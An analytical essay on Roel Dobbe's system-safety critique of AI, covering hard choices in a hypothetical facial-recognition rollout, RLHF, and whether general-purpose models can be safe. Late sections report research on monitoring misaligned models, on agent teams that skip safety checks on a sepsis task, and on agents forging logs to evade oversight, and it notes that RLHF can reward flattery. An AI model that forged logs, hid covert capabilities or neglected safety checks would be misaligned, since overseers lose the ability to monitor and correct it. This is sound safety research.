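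Not everyone accepts this. John Broome thinks it is merely vague in such cases which option is better, and others think one option is better or the two are equal, but we cannot tell which. If Broome is right, the practical point of *Hard Choices* still holds, since more data would not remove the vagueness. If we simply don't know the answer, the case for indeterminacy is weaker, though a city may have to act long before anyone finds out.

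Parity also gives Dobbe and colleagues a reason to deliberate instead of just picking. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that people may settle a vague case by drawing the line arbitrarily, but that the fact that two options are on a par does not in itself ever permit a coin toss. She thinks the chooser should commit to one of them, and that this commitment creates a new reason. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, would accept a random choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but not between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for one's mother.

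Chang's theory is about a single chooser. Dobbe and colleagues say they are reinterpreting it for many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power, but this changes the theory more than they acknowledge. Suppose the police chief firmly prefers cameras and a civil liberties group firmly prefers a ban, so neither finds the choice hard. A slightly cheaper camera contract would change neither side's mind, so the city as a whole, like Raz's undecided lawyer, would still have no preference. But neither side thinks the options are on a par.

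Conversely, Wang points out that a group of ethics experts could agree completely about which values matter, and also agree that no single way of weighting them is correct. A fair vote could settle the dispute between the police chief and the campaigners, but the experts have nothing to vote on until they each decide how to weight the values, which deliberation might help them do.

The definition of normative indeterminacy covers both situations, because it requires only that people lack a prior standard or a consensus. Most of the argument in *Hard Choices* would therefore hold without parity. Disagreement among people with unequal power is enough to show that developers shouldn't set the standard alone.

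### A city installs facial recognition

Dobbe and colleagues divide AI development into four practices, each with its own dilemma, and expect developers to keep returning to earlier practices. Their 2019 paper illustrates three of them, design, training and deployment, with Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. Their 2021 article adds a practice before these three and leaves out most of the Rekognition example. The city below is hypothetical, but the dilemmas and the facts about Rekognition come from the two papers.

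*Specification* means deciding what the system is for, whom it serves and who will run it, and its dilemma is between inclusion and resolution. The city could consult the police, shopkeepers, people who live near the cameras and people whom the police have wrongly arrested. Each added group makes the decision more legitimate, but also makes it harder to agree on requirements that a system can be built to meet. Leaving people out has drawbacks too. One example in the preprint is the residents of Phoenix who complained that Waymo had never asked whether they wanted to be part of its test of self-driving cars.

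*Featurization* means choosing what the model can represent. An *underfeaturized* model leaves out something people care about, and a *misfeaturized* one includes something it shouldn't. Without a record of skin colour, the city will struggle to check whether the software makes more mistakes with darker faces, but keeping one creates a sensitive database that a later government could misuse. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to rule out features that work technically but are wrong for the setting. The city might, for example, forbid the software to guess people's sexual orientation from their faces, which some researchers claim to have done.

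*Optimization* means adjusting the model and deciding which tests it must pass. The dilemma here is between verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks how it behaves in the world. Engineers usually summarize verification as "did we build the system right?" and validation as "did we build the right system?" Dobbe and colleagues swap the two questions in both versions, although their fuller descriptions mostly follow normal usage.

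The Rekognition dispute shows why a system needs both. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a collection of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommends for such a serious use. The threshold is the minimum confidence at which the software reports a match. Amazon's reply is a reasonable defence if the software is judged against its specification, but it is less reassuring about a police station where a busy officer may never change the setting. Dobbe and colleagues add that some of Amazon's recommended thresholds look arbitrary. The ACLU's test also has a weakness, because the organisation did not explain in detail how it compiled the arrest photographs.

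*Integration* means running the system among the people it affects. They need *exit*, the ability to leave, and *voice*, the ability to object and get a hearing. Dobbe and colleagues suggest that a city could preserve exit by letting vulnerable groups opt out of public facial recognition. This would be hard to do because the software has to scan a face before it can identify it, so the city would probably need to store the faces of people who had opted out. For voice, they suggest a standard user agreement that private contractors must pass on to everyone whose data the system uses. That would inform people, but a notice alone gives them no way to object. Since residents cannot easily avoid their own streets, the city would need something stronger, such as a complaints body with the power to switch cameras off.

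The four practices are good for exposing decisions that a developer might otherwise make without noticing, but it is unknown whether they lead to better decisions. The article calls the framework a "conceptual depiction," and neither version tests it on a project. The Rekognition case examines a dispute that had already happened. Later work such as *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) cites the article, but a citation is little evidence that the framework works. Researchers could test it by following several cities as they develop similar systems, some with the framework and some without, and comparing the complaints and wrongful stops that follow.

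### Can software learn that a choice is hard?

Dobbe and colleagues associate preference learning with *completeness*, the assumption that a person faced with any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. Preference learning doesn't need this assumption, which would misrepresent anyone who finds two options on a par. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists accept that a rational person can have incomplete preferences.

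Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that software should allow for incomplete preferences, where a person cannot compare two options. Developers of language models commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers. Someone who cannot compare the answers still has to choose, and may choose differently the next day. The software then treats her as an unreliable judge, even though she had no preference to report.

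But such preferences are difficult to collect. Wang notes that when someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona, the choice doesn't show whether she preferred Lisbon, picked at random or talked herself into it. An "incommensurable" button on the survey would help only if people could reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and Wang doubts that most can.

Wang proposes giving an AI system several reward models, each weighting the objectives slightly differently, and treating a choice as hard when the models disagree. Suppose a stricter match threshold would prevent 9 wrongful stops a year in the city but miss 90 more wanted people. If one model weights a wrongful stop as equal to missing 5 wanted people, preventing 9 stops is worth 45 misses, so the stricter threshold scores worse. If another weights a wrongful stop as equal to missing 20, preventing 9 stops is worth 180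 misses, and the stricter threshold scores better. The system therefore reports a hard choice. The models would still disagree if the stricter threshold missed 85 more people instead of 90, as the small-improvement argument requires. If it missed only 30 more, it would score better in both models.

Wang has proposed this but not built it. If it works, it answers the objection that software cannot represent a hard choice, but the city would still need to justify weights that run from 5 to 20 rather than from 1 to 1,000. The wider the range, the more choices count as hard, from none to nearly all. Choosing the range is a normative decision, so Dobbe and colleagues' question applies to it too.

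Philosophers disagree about what should happen after the system reports a hard choice. Goodman argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI cannot help people choose between options that are on a par. Chang is more optimistic and wants machines to recognise these choices so that a human can step in. Wang replies that a self-driving car cannot hand control to a human every time it faces a hard choice.

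People can avoid that problem by deliberating about the rule in advance. Wang describes a study of how far donated livers should travel in the United States. Sending them further helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transport. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and discarded any that did worse than another policy on some measures and no better on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining policies to the people responsible for it. The most promising way to combine the two approaches seems to be for software to narrow the options and show their trade-offs, and for people then to choose a rule that the software can apply quickly.

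### When to stop deliberating

Dobbe and colleagues conclude that deliberation is both the goal of AI safety and the means to it. This is the least convincing part of the article. A city could deliberate well for years while police keep going after the wrong people because of its cameras, or it could deliberate carefully and still choose a dangerous system. The goal in system safety is to prevent unacceptable losses, and deliberation matters because it helps people decide which losses those are.

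When deliberation is itself the goal, it also has no obvious end. The authors propose that developers and stakeholders resolve in advance any indeterminacy that would prevent the system from operating successfully, and leave the rest for stakeholders to judge as they use it. In the city, this might mean agreeing before launch on who may search the database, and deciding later exactly where to put the cameras. The rule is sensible, but it depends on what counts as success. The police and residents could disagree about which questions can wait, because the police may think the system succeeds when it finds suspects, while residents may think it succeeds only if it never leads to an innocent person's arrest.

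Dobbe and his coauthors also say that if dissent persists and no consensus emerges, people should still have the option of not building the system. Without that option, a consultation could end only in approval. But they do not say how much dissent should stop a project. The people a system would have helped have no say if one determined opponent can stop it, while opponents have little protection if the developer decides when dissent has gone on long enough.

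A vote would provide an end point. San Francisco's legislators voted in 2019 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition, and according to the preprint, a handful of American cities had done the same. Those who lost could campaign to reverse the decision. It is much less clear who could hold such a vote on a system that one company sells worldwide.

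## Whether a general-purpose AI model can be safe

A company that trains a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, sells it for uses that nobody has fixed in advance. The same model may polish a cover letter and advise a hospital. Dobbe thinks that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He came to this view over several years, starting from accident reports, and much of his reasoning is right even if this conclusion goes too far.

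### From accident reports to "safety washing"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is a much-cited list of ways machine learning can cause accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Deborah Raji and Dobbe took three problems from the list and looked for a real case of each. They were colleagues at AI Now when they wrote the paper.

Raji and Dobbe use the Tesla crash near Williston and the Uber crash in Tempe to illustrate "safe exploration", the principle that a system should do no harm while it is still learning. Researchers had already proposed technical safeguards for such cases, including a way for a human to interrupt the machine, which both cars had. Uber's managers could also check afterwards how operators had behaved at the wheel, but they rarely did. Raji and Dobbe conclude that the problem was how people engaged with the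 safeguards. They overstate the official support for this when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's safety culture to be the cause, since the board listed it as a contributing factor.

"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising a system when frequent checks would take too many resources. Raji and Dobbe's example is a version of IBM's Watson that advised on cancer treatment. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million in it over five years. Because privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, Watson worked from medical guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 American regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe write that the programme shut down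 as a result, which can't be right, since the article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017. Their comparison with IBM's genomics product is more useful, because it shows that machine learning is much better suited to genetic data, which are structured and consistent.

The last case concerns "negative side effects". Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. Raji and Dobbe point out that a company may know about such a harm and accept it because it falls on other people. The term "side effect" hardly conveys this. The three cases show that the 2016 list leaves out much of what investigators find, though they were hand-picked and so cannot establish how often AI accidents have organisational causes.

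In November 2023, political leaders and technology companies met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss "frontier models", meaning AI models capable enough to pose severe dangers. In *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece for the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Dobbe called such models "unsafe-by-design". He argued that talk of future superintelligence drew attention away from documented harms, and that licensing frontier models would protect the companies without making anyone safer. He drew a comparison with the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until a test came back negative. Nine people died of salmonella poisoning.

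The peanut scandal is a good argument against letting a company control its own tests, but not against licensing. Aviation, the industry Dobbe holds up as an example, certifies aircraft, and his 2025 brief quotes a passage from Leveson that lists the certification and licensing of critical systems among the concerns of system safety. His better point is that certifying an AI model would cover only one part of a system. Aviation regulators approve engines, but they also restrict which aircraft those engines can be installed in.

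### The curse of flexibility

Software isn't bound by physical limits, such as how much weight a bridge's steel can bear, so developers can keep adding functions until the design is too complex for anyone to specify or understand. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure often leads them to patch the software with another layer of code instead of redesigning it. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. Dobbe quotes her view that the worst problems come when people no longer know "what the software should do or even what it should not do".

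Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of the curse of flexibility. Its developers want one model to serve every customer, and they cannot see how it arrives at its answers. The companies that build products on the model know even less about it. When a hospital buys a tool for writing discharge letters, it cannot inspect the model inside, and the model's developer lacks the hospital's knowledge of its wards.

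Most of Dobbe's evidence is about how hard it is to see inside a model, whereas Leveson's sentence is about knowing what the software is supposed to do. People can know what something should do without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, but they knew what it was for and how much was too much. Similarly, a language model that only sorts a clinic's letters into five trays is as opaque as any other, yet the clinic can state exactly what it should do. The curse is worst for a chatbot that answers anyone about anything, because people know neither how it works nor exactly what it should do.

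### The argument of 2025

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, admitted that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs from general-purpose models. Dobbe replied within about a week that this was no surprise. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. People can judge safety only in a context of use, because harm comes from the interaction of a model with its users and surroundings.
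2. A general-purpose model has no fixed context, so nobody can work out what safety requires of it.
3. Its workings are opaque, so nobody can rule out unsafe outputs by inspecting it.
4. Filters and human feedback, which developers add after the basic training, can make its outputs more reliable, but reliability is not safety.
5. "Safe general-purpose AI" is therefore a contradiction in terms.

The report defines a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and filters. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the user, and therefore all the remedies that are not software, such as staff training, work procedures and bans. He also objects to calling a harm "unintended" just because the user did not intend it, since developers who know how a model tends to malfunction can foresee the harm, while a layperson usually can't.

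Dobbe and six co-authors argue against training models on human feedback in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani et al., 2024). In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. The usual aim is a helpful, honest and harmless model, but Dobbe and his co-authors object that developers leave these words vague. In one project, the developers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The aims also conflict. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences rewards flattery over truth. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry" is pleasant to use, but it may mislead people about what they are talking to.

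These are good reasons not to call human feedback a solution to AI safety, but they don't show that it improves *only* reliability. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues grant that it partly succeeds in making outputs more predictable, safe and controllable, at least in the uses designers intend. A model that usually refuses to explain how to make napalm is less dangerous in many settings than one that always explains. When a requirement is itself about safety, meeting it more reliably makes people safer, though how much depends on the setting.

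### From "cannot be called safe" to "unsafe by design"

Dobbe's texts conflate the conclusion that nobody can call a model safe on its own with the conclusion that general-purpose models are unsafe by design. Nobody can say whether a rope is safe without knowing what will hang from it, but that doesn't make the rope unsafe. If safety is a property only of whole systems, then calling a model alone "unsafe" is as meaningless as calling it "safe".

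To show that general-purpose AI models are unsafe, Dobbe would have to show that people cannot build a safe system around one. His own example of weather forecasts in aviation suggests that they sometimes can, since flights are safe even though the forecasts are unreliable.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, turn that idea into a design method. They agree with Dobbe that AI is too opaque for engineers to assure directly. Testing cannot show that a system fails less than once in a billion demands, as the most critical systems must. They therefore propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. For example, a language model might suggest a drug dose, and a short conventional program would reject any dose above the limit for the patient's weight. The hospital could then have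 strong grounds to believe that nobody will receive an overdose, while assuming very little about the model.

The method has limits that support Dobbe's argument. A guard needs a clear definition of danger, and sometimes it also needs AI, for example to recognise other vehicles on the road. A maximum dose is easy to specify, but nobody can specify an equivalent limit for a chatbot that discusses grief, tax and chemistry with strangers. "Unsafe by design" is therefore a much more plausible description of an open-ended chatbot than of the same model inside a narrow product.

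Dobbe's practical advice shifts in the same way. In the 2025 brief, he asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, answers "In some ways, yes", and suggests using simpler models in many safety-critical settings. That is sensible advice for a hospital that can choose a simpler model. The paper on human feedback goes much further and says that people need to stop building or relying on large general-purpose models. Justifying that would require weighing what people would lose by giving these models up, which the paper doesn't do.

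### Dangers that travel with the model

Some dangers depend on what a model can do, or tends to do, wherever people use it. For example, a model might be able to find and exploit flaws in most of the world's software. In Leveson's example, a gun is more dangerous in a mall than in a desert, but the danger also depends on the object, since a water pistol would be harmless in both places. She defines a hazard by what happens in the worst surrounding conditions, and when a company sells a model worldwide, some customer will probably use it in those conditions.

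In the 2023 article, Dobbe wrote that the inherent risks of more complex models had "nothing to do with" capabilities or intelligence. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that system safety would show where "AI capabilities cause unacceptable risks". These statements conflict, and the later one is more plausible.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the risk that the company's models will cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that assessment for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and suspected that its monitoring was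 weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions.

Even so, a model's capability depends partly on its context. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities, and whether a model can act covertly depends partly on who is watching. Later claims treat use inside the company separately from use by customers, and rely on monitoring and on confining the models to restricted environments. Limited capability also stops being a safeguard as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that automates AI research, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered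 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University draws on Dobbe to attack "inability arguments", in which a developer argues that a model is too weak to do large-scale harm. The essay objects that these arguments trace a path from a capability to harm, when good governance should start from the harm and work back. This is a fair point about method, and STPA also starts from the harm. But an analyst who works back from the harm may well find that the model's capability contributes to it.

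System safety allows for making a model safer by changing the model itself. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the general point that removing a hazard from the design is better than controlling it. (AUC is a common score for a model's performance.) For example, a chemical plant can add more alarms or switch to a non-toxic chemical, and the switch is usually better. Leaving a dangerous capability out of a model would also remove a hazard, by changing a single component.

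### When a team is less safe than one agent

Evidence for Dobbe's side comes from an experiment that kept the model the same and changed the organisation around it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of agents on the same jobs. In one job, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could do both on the test data, where 28 of 100 patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

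Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model as the single agent they were compared with. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the gap. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as somebody else's. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. In Leveson's terms, the manager had stated the constraint and given a controller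 the authority to enforce it. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from other sources, including research on bystanders and on the *Challenger* disaster.

This experiment is better evidence for Dobbe's main claim than most of his own cases, because the model was the same on both sides of each comparison. A developer who tested only the single agent would have missed the problem. But the models mattered too, since the same team structure produced a gap of 59 points with one model and 1 point with another. A model's gap could also change with the task, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all. The remedy aimed to restore the behaviour of a single well-trained agent, so it relied on the alignment training that Dobbe considers insufficient. The experiment also measured a narrow kind of safety, because a program that treated everyone would have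 scored perfectly.

### Who has taken up the ideas

Critics of current AI governance have used Dobbe's work mainly to argue that regulators focus too much on models. The Knight essay, which cites both the 2022 chapter and the 2025 brief, compares regulating models to building the $14.5 billion flood control system after Hurricane Katrina. That system addressed the broken levees but not the weakened public services that had also contributed to the deaths. The essay recommends that policymakers map the whole system behind a harm, bring in outside experts, and ask organisations that deploy AI to assess their particular uses rather than systemic risks. The last recommendation is risky on its own, because a hospital can assess its discharge letters but cannot assess whether the underlying model helps people build weapons.

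Kroll and colleagues cite the brief and the paper with Raji. They call good scores on tests of fairness, robustness or alignment necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety, which is the defensible half of Dobbe's conclusion. They also reject questions about risk "from AI", especially from hypothetical future inventions, because these distract from how risk arises in real systems. This objection seems inconsistent with their own discipline, in which engineers analyse unbuilt plants and accidents that have never happened so that they can prevent disasters.

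A 2026 essay applies Leveson's framework to the loss of human control over AI, the risk that Kroll and colleagues want to set aside. Its author, who modelled such risks at the UK's AI Security Institute, does not mention Dobbe. The essay examines whether each controller, from the company that runs an AI agent up to the courts, can see, understand, decide and act. For instance, a company monitors its agents through logs, so it cannot see what an agent is doing if the agent forges them. The essay argues that AI is unusual because a capable system can "act back" on the people and institutions above it. A leaking tank cannot forge its own gauge readings or lobby the regulator. This approach seems the best way to reconcile the two sides, because its analysis of the system includes the model's capabilities, which affect whether a control will hold.

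Dobbe's influence on official policy is harder to establish. The 2025 International AI Safety Report already recommended system safety approaches before he responded to it, and he complained only that its executive summary left them out. IISD, a policy research institute, reports that the 2026 edition recommends layering several kinds of protection and highlights threat modelling, capability evaluations and incident reporting. Dobbe asked for incident reporting in 2022, but the idea is common in aviation safety, and capability evaluations are the kind of test he thinks policymakers rely on too much. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations, so it could not have endorsed his advice to avoid general-purpose models in safety-critical work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has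 a section called "System safety assessment", but engineers were using that phrase long before Dobbe.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was still in draft when Dobbe wrote the brief. He wanted it to go beyond technical product standards, and criticised the drafters for dividing technical and non-technical measures between separate working groups. The final code, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks, assign responsibility for them within the company and report serious incidents. Those duties are consistent with system safety, but the brief proposed no specific clauses, so little in the code can be traced to it. The code also assumes that companies will keep building general-purpose models.
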